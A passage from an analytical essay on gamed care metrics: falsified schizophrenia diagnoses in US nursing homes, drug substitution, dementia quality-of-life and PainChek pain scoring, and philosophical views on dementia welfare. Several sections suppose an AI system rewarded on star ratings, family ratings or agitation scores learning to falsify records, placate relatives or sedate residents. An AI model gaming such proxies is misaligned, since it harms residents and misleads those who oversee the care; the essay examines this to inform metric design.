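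$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{long-stay residents who received an antipsychotic}}{\text{all long-stay residents}},$$

where both numbers leave out anyone whose form listed schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome. The exclusions are sensible, since a person with schizophrenia may well need an antipsychotic. But they made a home's score depend on a diagnosis that the home itself reported.

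Homes have good reasons to care about the score. Connole (2026), in *Providers Beware of CMS Changes for Measuring Antipsychotics*, quotes a consultant as saying that many hospitals have preferred nursing homes, and that a home usually needs at least three stars to be one. Ohio also uses the measure in setting incentive payments under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to LAO's *ODM Clarifies How Antipsychotics will Impact QIP* (2026).

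CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) explains that the agency scores homes against one another, ranking them on the current version of the measure and dividing them into ten equal groups. A tenth of homes will therefore always be in the bottom group, however few antipsychotics they give, and an honest home can fall in the ranking because others have falsified their records.

### How a diagnosis improves the score

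Suppose a nursing home has 100 long-stay residents, none with an excluded condition, and gives antipsychotics to 20 of them. It can lower its rate in several ways.

| What the home does | Residents on antipsychotics | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| Takes ten residents off the drugs | 10 | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| Falsely records schizophrenia in ten who take them | 20 | 10 of 90, or 11% |
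| Switches ten to a different kind of sedating drug | 10 | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| Discharges ten who take them | 10 | 10 of 90, or 11% |

Taking ten residents off the drugs properly may require more staff, more training and more patience at bath time. A nursing home can get almost the same score in a few minutes by recording ten false diagnoses, which leaves the residents' treatment unchanged.

HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (March 2026), a companion report based on the same 40 inspections, quotes a nurse who admitted that her facility routinely added the diagnosis "to help our quality measures". At one home, the reported antipsychotic rate dropped from more than 80% to 5% within a few years as staff systematically added schizophrenia to residents' records.

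It's worth working out what a drop like that requires. If a home gives antipsychotics to $A$ of its $N$ residents and falsely diagnoses $x$ of those $A$, its reported rate is

$$\frac{A - x}{N - x}.$$

If 80 of 100 residents were on the drugs and prescribing did not change, the home would have to diagnose 79 of the 80 to lower its published rate to 5%. That rate would then cover only the remaining 21 residents. The real home may also have changed some prescriptions, but families could have learned almost nothing from a figure of 5% about how it treated most of its residents.

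Some of the falsification was highly organised. Staff printed lists of residents for clinicians to diagnose. A nurse practitioner added schizophrenia to dozens of records in a single day after someone called to say that the drugs were "triggering something". Other staff sent CMS "corrections" to old forms that had been accurate. Company officials instructed two homes to diagnose schizophrenia in medicated residents who had any of the more than 200 conditions under a "schizophrenia umbrella", including epilepsy, alcoholism and coma. Some employees objected, and those at one home said the director of nursing refused to sign off their assessments until they added the diagnoses.

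In some homes, alerts in the electronic records identified residents who had an antipsychotic prescription but no schizophrenia diagnosis, and prompted nurses to add one. An AI system that managed a company's records and was rewarded for the star rating could easily learn to do the same, because changing an entry takes much less effort than teaching aides how to bathe a frightened resident.

The false entries also undermined other safeguards. Medicare requires a pharmacist to review every resident's drugs at least monthly and to look for antipsychotics prescribed without a good reason, and a schizophrenia diagnosis supplied one. One medical director diagnosed a 77-year-old with schizophrenia without seeing or evaluating the patient, and acknowledged doing so because he had already prescribed an antipsychotic. Another admitted changing diagnoses so that inspectors wouldn't cite the home.

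Altering the record also harmed residents. Staff sometimes attributed the symptoms of an infection to schizophrenia before anyone had properly assessed them, and people with dementia missed out on dementia care. Homes also failed to tell families. The court-appointed guardian of a 78-year-old woman didn't know about the diagnosis and had to report to the court the following month.

HHS OIG made three recommendations to CMS:

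- build on its efforts to reduce false diagnoses, for example by publishing its audit findings and considering larger fines
- use more data to find suspicious homes, such as those with many new diagnoses, frequent corrections or an owner whose other homes raise similar concerns
- do more to ensure that residents and families are fully informed when a home gives antipsychotics

CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with any of the three recommendations and asked HHS OIG to close them, citing work already under way. HHS OIG still lists them as open and unimplemented, with the next update due in May 2027.

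### How common the false diagnoses were

The 40 inspections can't be used to answer this question. They took place between 2018 and 2021, and HHS OIG chose them partly because inspectors had cited homes for this kind of problem. National data provide some evidence, but it is mixed.

Schizophrenia affects less than 1% of the population (Fortune, 2023), and symptoms usually start in the teens or early adulthood, so many new cases among people in their eighties would be very unusual. An earlier HHS OIG study compared the homes' forms with Medicare claims, the bills that doctors and hospitals send to the insurer. According to Project PAUSE (2025), a coalition that campaigns against the measure, the study found that in 2018 nearly a third of residents aged 65 and over whose forms listed schizophrenia had no Medicare claim for it.

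*Technical Expert Panel for Refinement of the Nursing Home Antipsychotic Medication Measures* (2023), by the CMS contractor Acumen, found a smaller mismatch. In similar records from 2021, about 10% of long-stay residents with a schizophrenia diagnosis had no supporting claim. The figure may be lower partly because Acumen accepted claims for other disorders, such as delusional disorder, which members of its expert panel said were not schizophrenia. A missing claim also doesn't prove that a diagnosis is false, because a nurse may, for example, have copied it from an old hospital letter.

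Acumen also reported that schizophrenia diagnoses on the forms rose significantly between 2012 and 2022. Its panellists suggested two innocent explanations, that people with schizophrenia are living longer and that more homes specialise in psychiatric care.

The best evidence against widespread gaming comes from a study by Theresa Shireman of Brown University and her colleagues, described in Michigan Medicine's *Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes*. They tested whether the trend in new diagnoses of the excluded conditions among residents with dementia changed when CMS launched its campaign in 2012 or when it added antipsychotic use to the star rating in 2015. They found no increase associated with either policy.

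This seriously challenges the idea that homes everywhere started inventing diagnoses as soon as they had a reason to, but it is a weaker challenge to the idea that some homes did. A study of this design looks for a sudden change at a known date, so it might miss false diagnosis that spread slowly from one company to another. A national average also might not reveal a few homes that diagnosed nearly everybody. False diagnoses were probably common in a minority of homes and account for some but not all of the national rise.

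Intent may be hard to establish even in a particular home, because the score can improve without anybody having decided to cheat. AAPACN, an association for nurses in this field, quotes a director of nursing who says overworked doctors ask nurses for their opinion. The nurse, with the quality measure in mind, suggests schizophrenia and the doctor goes along with it, often without either of them fully understanding the criteria.

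### Switching drugs and moving residents

A home can also replace one sedating drug with another. Manatt's *Assessing the Impact of the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* argues that the measure may have increased inappropriate prescribing of anticonvulsants, antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs and opioids, which it does not count. Project PAUSE says HHS OIG's reviews reached a similar conclusion about other psychotropics (drugs that act on the mind).

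Nursing homes may be replacing antipsychotics with anticonvulsants, but a national rise in anticonvulsant prescriptions would not prove it, because prescriptions could rise for other reasons, such as treating nerve pain. To test for substitution properly, researchers would have to follow residents who came off antipsychotics, record what they received instead, and compare them with similar residents in homes under less pressure to reduce antipsychotic use. Still, homes have a clear incentive to substitute, and the measure could miss a lot of questionable prescribing. Rau cites an estimate that a quarter of Medicare patients with dementia, in nursing homes and elsewhere, receive potentially inappropriate antipsychotics or other brain-altering drugs.

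In April 2026 the FDA approved a combination of dextromethorphan and bupropion, the first drug for agitation in dementia that isn't an antipsychotic. Consultant360 lists drowsiness among its common side effects. The combination may be a better treatment, but a home that switches residents to it from antipsychotics will improve its score even if it isn't.

A regulator could respond by counting all psychotropic drugs, the wider group that *Trends in psychotropic drug use in nursing home residents with dementia* (Albers, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) examines in Dutch homes. That would catch most substitution, but it would also penalise a home for treating a resident's depression. Which drugs count as antipsychotics was also disputed. Panellists asked Acumen to remove carbamazepine from its draft list because it is an anticonvulsant. They classified the drug correctly, but removing it leaves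 homes free to use it as a substitute.

Finally, a home can discharge the residents who need the most care, or refuse to admit them. Project PAUSE cites a 2022 government report in which behavioural symptoms and psychiatric disorders were the most prominent risk factors for being discharged alive. Nobody knows how many of those discharges were related to the measure.

### The objection that the measure deters good treatment

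Project PAUSE wants CMS to drop the measure from the star rating. It argues mainly that the measure counts all antipsychotic use outside the three excluded conditions, whether or not the patient needs the drug. Acumen's panellists made the same point, and noted that the exclusions do not cover other severe mental illnesses, such as bipolar disorder. Manatt adds that the FDA approved two antipsychotics, in 2016 and 2023, specifically for psychiatric symptoms of Alzheimer's and related diseases. A home that specialises in difficult cases may therefore look worse than its neighbours. The coalition says homes respond by withholding necessary treatment and turning people away.

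The people making this argument have interests in the outcome. The coalition's co-chairs run the American Society of Consultant Pharmacists and the Alliance for Aging Research, which also supported Manatt's paper. The coalition also includes LeadingAge, an association of care providers, whose members would benefit from better ratings and lighter regulation. *Trump administration weighs looser policies on nursing home antipsychotic use*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, quotes the *Washington Post* describing a sustained lobbying campaign by groups backed by antipsychotic manufacturers. Of the 12 members of Acumen's panel, three had ties to Project PAUSE that they hadn't disclosed when nominated, and a fourth worked full-time for a drug company.

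The campaign also targets the FDA's warning about deaths. Peschin (2024), who heads the Alliance for Aging Research, called for a reanalysis of the data behind it. Citeline's *US FDA In 'First Stages' Of Reconsidering Black Box For Antipsychotics* reports that drug companies want the warning applied case by case instead of to the whole class.

The objection still has merit. A measure that penalises every prescription will almost certainly deter some good ones, and the right rate is not zero. A woman who is terrified by hallucinations, and has not been helped by anything else, may be better off with the drug despite the risk. But the evidence about how often homes deny such people treatment is mostly testimony. In *CMS to Take Fresh Look at ‘Supporting Clinically Indicated’ Antipsychotics* (Connole, 2026), for example, a consultant to nursing homes describes facilities that stop the drugs,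 see behaviour get worse and have to start them again. The 40 inspections include equally vivid accounts of homes giving the drugs to residents who should not have had them.

Excluding more conditions would be a compromise, but it would make sense only if somebody checked the diagnoses, because each new exclusion would give homes another one to falsify. CMS has said it is re-examining its policy in order to support "clinically indicated use" while still discouraging inappropriate prescribing.

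### Checking the homes' records against insurance claims

In January 2026 CMS began checking nursing homes' forms against claims from Medicare and Medicaid and similar records from private Medicare plans. Before that, it relied entirely on what the homes reported. A resident now counts as receiving an antipsychotic if either the form or a pharmacy claim shows one, and claims must support any diagnosis used to exclude a resident from the rate.

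CMS calculated that the change would raise the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%. Connole reports that the average in the published ratings rose from 14.5% in October 2025 to 16.7% in January 2026.

That increase reflects a change in reporting and doesn't mean that homes had started sedating more people. Nor does it measure how much they had cheated, because part of it comes from a wider definition. The old form covered seven days and missed some people who took the drugs, while the new measure covers prescriptions filled at any time in the quarter and includes some people who don't take them. Provider Magazine gives the example of a woman with dementia whose nursing home manages her behaviour without drugs. During a two-day hospital stay, staff there put her on an antipsychotic, and the pharmacy fills the prescription before the nursing home can cancel it. She now counts against the home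 even if she never takes another dose.

Claims are better evidence than the form because they come from somebody else. A nurse can no longer remove a resident from the count just by ticking "schizophrenia". But the check is weaker when a doctor is involved, since a doctor who makes a false diagnosis can also put it on a claim. Provider Magazine advises homes to have doctors review antipsychotics and related diagnoses, including schizophrenia, during visits so that they can appear on the claim. This is good practice if the diagnosis is true, but if it is false, the review would create the evidence that CMS looks for. A claim from before the resident moved in is more convincing because the home had no influence over it.

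CMS has had to correct the new measure several times:

- In March 2026 it replaced its published lists of drug codes, which were out of date, though its own calculations had used the right ones.
- In April it fixed an error that had counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide* notes that the effect on scores was small, but CMS also reset the cut-offs between the ten groups.
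- In October it removed hospice patients whom it had included by mistake because its data were incomplete. They made up about 2% of the residents in the measure for the first quarter, according to AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure*.

These errors are modest, and a regulator that combines several databases should expect some. The California Department of Health Care Services' *SNF ASP Policy Letter 26-001* (2026) keeps the old definition instead of adopting the new version for one of the state's own nursing home programmes, so a false entry on the form could still help a home in that programme.

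CMS also audits schizophrenia diagnoses. In a 2022 pilot, auditors found records with no proper psychiatric evaluation and behaviour attributed to schizophrenia that was due to dementia. CMS made the audits routine in 2023 and lowers the quality rating of homes that fail. These are close to held-out audits, since the auditor looks for evidence of the illness itself instead of accepting the entry that produced the score. They would deter more cheating if CMS published the results, as HHS OIG wants.

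A planned change to inspections could weaken this protection. ACHCA (2026) reports that about 10% of homes would qualify for shorter, more targeted inspections, and that these would probably be homes with five stars and no failed schizophrenia audit. The audit condition helps only if CMS has audited the home. An unaudited home could use false data to get a high rating and then face less scrutiny because of that rating.

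### What the measure achieved

Despite the gaming, fewer residents seem to be on the drugs. Connole, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the share of long-stay residents receiving antipsychotics has fallen by a third since 2011, to about 17%, which implies it began at about 25%. With some 470,000 long-stay residents, that is roughly 40,000 fewer people on the drugs at any one time. The 17% figure is in line with the revised measure, so false diagnoses that claims data can expose don't explain the whole fall. But the true improvement may be much smaller, since Acumen described the decrease in use between 2012 and 2022 as slight.

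The public rating probably explains only part of the decline in antipsychotic use. *The Impact of Changing the CMS Nursing Home Compare 5-Star Ratings* (Fashaw, Shireman and colleagues, 2020) tracked residents with dementia from 2013 to 2016. At the start, 29% of White and Black residents and 34% of Hispanic residents were taking antipsychotics. Use was already falling significantly in all three groups before CMS added the drugs to the star rating. The wider campaign, which included training and public pressure, may have mattered more, or doctors may have been responding to the FDA's warning.

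Treatment became only slightly shorter for residents who did start an antipsychotic. *Impact of national partnership to improve dementia care on antipsychotic use duration* followed 43,668 new courses of treatment in residents with dementia. The average time on the drug during the first six months of treatment fell from 125.9 days before the 2012 campaign to 120.5 days after it, and stayed there after the 2015 change to the ratings. Residents in the later periods were somewhat more likely to stop within six months (adjusted hazard ratios of 1.17 and 1.19). An average of four months is still hard to reconcile with advice to use the drugs briefly.

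A lower rate should mean fewer deaths from the drugs, if homes didn't replace them with something equally dangerous. Whether residents are better off in other ways depends on what happened after the prescriptions stopped. Her home's antipsychotic rate would be the same whether the woman who hated the shower now has an aide with a cup, a different sedative, or nothing while she screams through every bath.

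## Judging pain and quality of life in people with dementia

An AI system could ask the woman who hated the shower whether she is happier now, and many people with dementia can answer such questions. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives in explaining the difference*, cite evidence that people with mild to moderate dementia can reliably rate their own quality of life. As the disease progresses, they lose the memory, attention and language needed to answer, and somebody else has to judge for them. A system that assumed nobody with a diagnosis could answer would ignore the best evidence about many of them.

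### Self-ratings and other people's ratings

The most common questionnaire, the QOL-AD, has 13 items, such as physical health, marriage and doing chores. Each item is scored from 1 to 4, so totals run from 13 to 52. The person with dementia answers about herself, and a relative or staff member can fill in a second copy about her.

People with dementia and their observers usually give different scores on the QOL-AD, and the observers' scores are lower on average. Engel and colleagues pooled 96 studies and found an average score of 34.7 from people with dementia and 30.4 from their observers. *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer’s Disease (QoL-AD)*, based on 1,330 people in home care or nursing homes, reports a similar gap, 33.2 against 29.8.

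Some of the gap comes from the wording of the question. An observer can give her own opinion of her mother's quality of life or guess what her mother would say. Across all the questionnaires, observers who gave their own opinion rated quality of life about half a standard deviation lower than the person did (0.53, 95% CI 0.46 to 0.61), while those who guessed the person's answer rated it 0.25 lower. In one study that tried both, people with dementia gave an average rating of 34.7, their relatives' guesses averaged 32.1, and the relatives' own opinions averaged 29.5.

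Adding four points to every relative's rating would correct the average but would do little to correct the rating for any particular resident. In the few studies that measured it, agreement between the person and the observer was only 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything under 0.5 counts as poor. When observers tried to guess the person's answer, agreement rose only to 0.36. *Health‐related Quality of Life in People living with Dementia* (Buchholz, Engel and colleagues, 2025) examined 174 pairs for errors in both directions, which an average can hide.

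Observers and residents also judge the resident's life by different standards. People with dementia tend to compare themselves with others their age, while relatives compare them with how they used to be. Staff may compare them with the other residents. Observers' own state also seems to affect their ratings. Engel and colleagues list a carer's mood, feelings about dementia and sense of burden among the things that may affect the gap between observers' and residents' ratings. *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) found no overall difference between staff and family ratings, but the staff's ratings were linked to their own distress.

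If developers reward a care home's AI system for how highly daughters and sons rate a resident's quality of life, the system could improve its score without helping the resident. It could send the family cheerful photographs, take over their paperwork and answer their messages immediately. They would feel less burdened, which is good, but they might then rate the resident's life more highly even if nothing in it had changed.

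Self-ratings can also mislead. Depression can lower them, and some people are unaware of how ill they are. A woman who cried all morning may forget it and say after lunch that she has had a nice day. Short questions about how she feels now, asked several times a day, would rely less on her memory, and a machine could ask them more patiently than most people.

The gap also grows as dementia becomes more severe. When observers gave their own view, the gap was 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia, 0.74 in moderate and 1.28 in severe, although the last figure comes from only four comparisons. Residents may be losing the ability to answer the questions, or relatives may be grieving over losses that residents no longer feel.

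### Scoring pain by watching

When residents cannot say whether they are in pain, staff use scales much like those for newborns. One of the best known is PAINAD (Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia). An observer scores the resident 0, 1 or 2 on each of five items: breathing, unhappy sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily someone can console them. A total of 2 or more out of 10 counts as pain. The assessment takes about two minutes.

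A resident can score 2 without being in any pain. A frightened expression and distressed pacing each add a point, so a man looking for his late wife may score as if he were in pain. In *The story of pain in people with dementia*, Patrascu, Berge and colleagues (2025) write that behaviour typical of pain can be identical to behaviour typical of dementia. They count more than 35 observer-rated pain scales from the past 40 years and conclude that observer ratings of pain have low validity and reliability.

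One way to judge pain more accurately is to watch the resident move, because someone with a bad hip may look peaceful in a chair but wince when someone lifts her leg. With a scale called MOBID-2, a nurse moves the resident's hands, arms and legs, turns her in bed and helps her sit on the edge. The nurse rates the pain from 0 to 10 based on the resident's face, her sounds and whether she tries to protect herself.

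### How PainChek produces a score

PainChek is a phone and tablet app that automates part of this judgement. The carer points the camera at the resident's face for three seconds. The app then checks for nine small muscle movements associated with pain, such as tightened eyelids, a wrinkled nose or parted lips, and adds a point for each one it detects.

The carer then works through a checklist of 33 further signs, ticking yes or no. Nine concern the voice, seven movement, seven behaviour, four activity and six the body. The app adds everything up:

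$$\text{score} = \underbrace{F}_{\text{camera, 0–9}} + \underbrace{C}_{\text{carer, 0–33}}.$$

A total of 0–6 means no pain, 7–11 mild, 12–15 moderate and 16 or more severe.

The AI therefore supplies at most nine of the 42 points. If the camera detected all nine facial signs and the carer ticked nothing, the app would report mild pain. If a carer ticked 16 boxes, the app could report severe pain in a resident whose face was still. PainChek is mostly a structured observer rating, and an AI system trained to lower its score would have to influence what carers tick as well as what the camera detects.

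Care homes already use PainChek on a large scale. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* draws on 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 residents in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The FDA allows PainChek to be sold in the United States for use with nursing home residents who have moderate to severe dementia and can't communicate verbally (FDA, 2025). The agency permits its use only as an aid to professional judgement, and warns that a falsely high score could lead to inappropriate treatment and a falsely low one to untreated pain.

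### What the validation studies compared

The main American study enrolled residents of five nursing homes and analysed data from 103 of them. One rater used PainChek while another, unaware of the result, used the Abbey Pain Scale, an older six-item checklist. PainChek's *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices* gives the company's account of the results.

| Abbey category | PainChek agreed | 95% confidence interval | Target |
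|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 92.6% | 88.7–96.8% | Lower limit above 85% (met) |
| Mild | 69.1% | 62.0–76.1% | Lower limit above 73% (missed) |
| Moderate | 75% | 65.4–86.8% | Estimate above 73% (met) |
| Severe | 83.3% | 66.7–100% | Estimate above 73% (met) |

The target for moderate and severe pain was easier than the one for mild pain, and neither category would have met the stricter target. Few residents had severe pain, and only 25% of PainChek's "severe" results were severe again when raters repeated the assessment. *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) reports from the same study that PainChek was more consistent overall than the Abbey scale when repeated (0.73 against 0.59).

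PainChek did less well in a London study of 63 hospital patients with dementia, *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025). The app's total score correlated with PAINAD at 0.53 when patients were resting and 0.79 after they had moved. But at rest, 86% of PainChek assessments found no pain, while PAINAD detected pain in 40% of patients. A system that offered painkillers only when PainChek detected pain would have treated far fewer people than one using PAINAD, and the study can't show which would have been right.

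Two people using PainChek on the same resting patient chose the same category 78% of the time. This sounds good until one calculates kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. Because nearly everyone fell into the "no pain" category, $p_e$ was about 74%, and kappa was only 0.15. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one category dominates, and an alternative statistic designed for such cases gave 0.76. The fairest conclusion is that a sample with so few patients in pain was a poor test of whether raters agree about pain.

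All these comparisons are between one observer rating and another. As with newborns, the researchers had no self-reports to check the scores against. Sampson and colleagues would expect PainChek to agree with the Abbey scale because both rest on similar ideas about what pain looks like. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* (Viderman, Kalikanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a different program, OpenFace, which had trouble even detecting the faces of elderly people and people with dementia.

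But some of the London patients might have been able to report their own pain, since nearly two in five had mild or very mild dementia. All but one needed someone else to consent for them, but a person who can't weigh up a research project may still be able to say that her knee hurts. Comparing the app with patients' own reports would give stronger evidence than comparing it with another checklist, though it would leave some doubt about people with more severe dementia.

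PainChek's maker has been closely involved in much of the research. The American validation abstract has five authors, two of whom worked for PainChek and had helped develop the system, which they described in Atee, Hoti and Hughes (2018), *A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System*. PainChek Ltd also funded Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026), *Digital decoding of the multidimensional pain experience in people living with dementia*. The London study lists only university and hospital affiliations for its authors.

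### Does a pain score change anyone's care?

A valid pain score helps a patient only if someone acts on it. *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* noted in 2021 that no research had yet tested whether the app improved clinical outcomes. An Australian trial was under way then, but there still seems to be no published trial showing that PainChek by itself changes treatment or reduces distress.

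Evidence about older scales isn't encouraging. *Systematic pain assessment in nursing homes* reports a trial in which staff in randomly chosen homes learned to assess pain regularly, mostly with observational scales. Neither the residents' wellbeing nor their observed pain changed significantly compared with the other homes. This may be because assessing pain doesn't always lead to treating it. *Pain Assessment for Individuals with Advanced Dementia in Care Homes* describes a study in which high Abbey scores did not lead to painkillers, while the most disturbed residents got more sedatives.

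Reports on individual care providers are more favourable to PainChek. A PainChek web page reports that Dovehaven, a British care group, requires a PainChek assessment before staff give any as-needed benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. According to the page, benzodiazepine use fell by 58%, distress incidents by 41% and severe pain by 67%. There was no comparison group, and severe pain was measured by PainChek's own score, most of which comes from boxes that staff tick. The drop in sedative use is more persuasive because it isn't measured by that score, though something else may have caused it. *Clinical impact of a multifaceted intervention aimed at decreasing distress* also can't isolate PainChek's effect, because it evaluated a programme that introduced PainChek along with a workshop, a working laundry room and more time in the garden.

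### Treating pain to reduce agitation

The best-known evidence that pain causes agitation is a Norwegian trial, *Efficacy of treating pain to reduce behavioural disturbances* (2011). Husebo, Ballard and colleagues enrolled 352 significantly agitated residents with moderate to severe dementia and randomly assigned their 60 nursing home units to usual care or eight weeks of pain treatment.

Doctors chose the treatment from four steps, depending on what the resident already took and whether she could swallow:

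1. paracetamol, up to 3 grams a day
2. morphine, up to 20 milligrams a day
3. a skin patch containing buprenorphine, another opioid
4. pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain

About two-thirds of residents needed only paracetamol. Residents qualified because they were agitated, whether or not anyone thought they were in pain, and just over half had clinically relevant pain scores at the start.

Nurses rated how often each resident showed 29 kinds of agitated behaviour, and total scores could range from 29 to 203. After eight weeks, scores in the treated group had fallen by 7.0 points more than in the control group (95% CI 3.7 to 10.3), a difference of 17%. Pain scores also improved. Agitation worsened again in the four weeks after treatment stopped, as one would expect if the painkillers had been working.

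Opioids can also make people too drowsy to be agitated. Husebo and colleagues reply that only about a quarter of the treated residents received sedating drugs, and that the group did no worse on cognition or daily activities, which is fairly reassuring. The lack of a placebo is a bigger weakness. The researchers tried to keep the nurses who supplied the ratings from knowing which treatment a unit had received, but admitted that this is hard in a nursing home.

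Later placebo-controlled trials have been disappointing. In *Does paracetamol improve quality of life, discomfort, pain and neuropsychiatric symptoms* (2020), Van Dam, Achterberg and colleagues, including Husebo, gave 95 Dutch residents six weeks of paracetamol and six weeks of placebo, in random order. Quality of life rose by 1.3 points out of 100 on paracetamol and 1.5 on placebo, and discomfort, pain and agitation did not differ significantly. Patrascu and colleagues, also including Husebo, report that a placebo-controlled trial of buprenorphine found no benefit either, and that side effects were considerable when residents also took antidepressants.

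Treating pain may still help people with dementia, despite the Dutch result. Van Dam and colleagues chose residents with a low quality of life and left out anyone already on regular painkillers. Only about a third of those chosen had clinically relevant pain, so most had little or no pain for paracetamol to relieve. But the later trials make it more likely that expectations influenced some of the Norwegian ratings. Doctors still disagree about when to try painkillers. NHS Scotland's *managing symptoms of stress and distress in dementia* suggests considering paracetamol for agitation even when there is no obvious pain. Claud Regnard, a palliative care doctor quoted in Bonifer's *Schmerztherapie bei Demenz*, thinks painkillers should come at the end of the search for a cause.

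### What a reward for calm would teach

Suppose a nursing home's AI system recommends drugs, and its developers reward it for lowering agitation scores. The system could learn to treat pain, as the Norwegian trial might suggest, but it could also learn to sedate residents, which earns the same reward. Sedation would also improve the score of a home judged on how often residents shout. Husebo and colleagues compare the 17% advantage in their trial with advantages over placebo of 3%, 13% and 18% in three trials of the antipsychotic risperidone.

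Sedation also has an advantage, from the system's point of view, in working whatever the cause. Let $s$ be the share of agitated residents whose agitation comes from pain, $r$ the number of points by which painkillers lower their scores, and $q$ the number by which a sedative lowers everybody's. If the system can't tell who is in pain and must choose one drug for all, it will prefer the sedative whenever

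$$q > s\,r.$$

If pain causes the agitation in half the residents and treating it lowers their agitation scores by 14 points, painkillers lower the average score by 7. A sedative that lowers every resident's score by 8 points reduces the average more, even though it leaves half the residents in pain.

With a good pain assessment, the system would give painkillers instead of sedatives to residents in pain, because 14 points is better than 8. It would still sedate the others, including people who were lonely, bored or in need of the toilet.

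Adding a pain score to the reward would help only if sedation didn't lower that score too. On PainChek, a heavily sedated resident might gain a point for prolonged resting, but she would probably lose several because she made fewer sounds and movements and resisted care less. It would be safer to treat agitation as an alarm and require a search for its cause before anyone gives a sedative, as Dovehaven does for pain. The home could also record how long each resident is awake. If a resident improves on a painkiller, staff can stop it briefly to see whether the distress returns, though this test can itself cause distress.

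### Whose welfare counts

Finding out how a resident feels is difficult, and philosophers also disagree about whether her present feelings should decide how others treat her. This second question doesn't arise for a preterm baby or a hen, because neither has a former self whose settled convictions might conflict with its present feelings.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student had described her as one of the happiest people he had known. She painted much the same picture every day and turned the pages of mystery novels in no particular order. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if Margo, while still well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any later life-threatening illness.

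Dworkin separates two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, and Margo still has them. Critical interests are in living a life one considers good, for example by being a loyal friend or doing worthwhile work. Dworkin thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own convictions. Margo can no longer see her life as a whole, so he thinks doctors should respect the decision she made when she could.

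Rebecca Dresser, replying in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), doubts that most people plan their lives as a coherent story. People who sign advance directives also know little about what dementia will be like for them, and once they are ill they can't reconsider as other patients can. Dresser points out that Margo enjoys her days, and argues that carers and doctors should give priority to the interests the patient has now.

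Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), thinks both overlook that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, which is more than wanting them. A person who values something thinks she would be wrong to stop caring about it, and her self-respect may depend on how well she lives up to it. She can value things without remembering her whole life. Jaworska argues that such a person retains some autonomy even if she can't work out how to act on her values, because other people can do that for her.

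The dispute affects how to interpret the gap in quality-of-life ratings. A son who gives his mother a low score because she no longer reads may be wrong about how she feels, but he may still be right that she has lost something she cared about deeply. On Dworkin's view, that loss counts even if she has forgotten it, so measuring her feelings more accurately wouldn't settle the disagreement.

### One resident, three objectives

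Ruth, a hypothetical resident, is a retired judge with moderately severe dementia and painful arthritis. Years ago she wrote that she would rather be in pain than have drugs cloud her mind. She has forgotten this, and being drowsy doesn't bother her now. Before lunch she likes to lay the tables. She straightens every fork, is ashamed when she miscounts and tells visitors that the job has to be done properly.

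An AI system has to recommend one of three plans, with these invented effects.

| Plan | Hours in pain per day | Hours drowsy per day | Days per week she lays the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol only | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Paracetamol and a small opioid dose at bedtime | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Opioid patch | 1 | 8 | 0 |

If Dworkin is right, Ruth's earlier conviction governs and the objective is to minimise drowsiness, so the system should choose paracetamol alone. If Dresser is right, the objective is the best balance of present experience. Ruth's pleasure in laying the tables counts, but it lasts twenty minutes and the patch spares her five hours of pain, so the system should probably choose the patch. On Jaworska's view, Ruth values laying the tables and the system should help her do it, so it should choose the bedtime dose, which lets her sleep and leaves her alert by mid-morning.

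A system trained to minimise PainChek scores or agitation would very likely choose the patch. Its designers would have ended up close to Dresser's answer without considering her argument, because a camera and a checklist can detect discomfort but not a promise Ruth made to herself. To follow Dworkin, they would need Ruth's old letters or the testimony of people who knew her, and to follow Jaworska, they would need someone to notice the forks.

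The bedtime dose seems the best plan here, since it respects what Ruth cares about now and leaves her in only moderate pain. That judgement depends on how severe the pain is and how long it lasts. If the six hours on paracetamol alone were agony instead of an ache, it would be very hard to justify leaving her in it for a conviction she no longer holds. And if even the bedtime dose left her in agony for three hours a day, the patch would be better, though she would no longer lay the tables.

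## Danish inspection of broiler chickens' feet at slaughter

Sore feet on a chicken are much easier to judge than Ruth's pain, because an inspector can examine the feet after slaughter. Since 2002 Danish inspectors have examined feet from every flock of broilers slaughtered in the country, and officials can make producers with bad scores keep fewer birds. Severe sores have become far less common. The decline is one of the better arguments for tying sanctions to an outcome measure, even though inspectors missed many severe sores and a bird with healthy feet may still walk badly.

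### How inspectors score a flock

Footpad dermatitis is an inflammation of the skin on the underside of the foot. *Welfare of broilers on farm* describes how it can progress to dead tissue and ulcers. Broilers spend their whole lives, usually about five weeks, on the same litter, and their droppings build up in it. If the litter gets wet, ammonia burns their feet.

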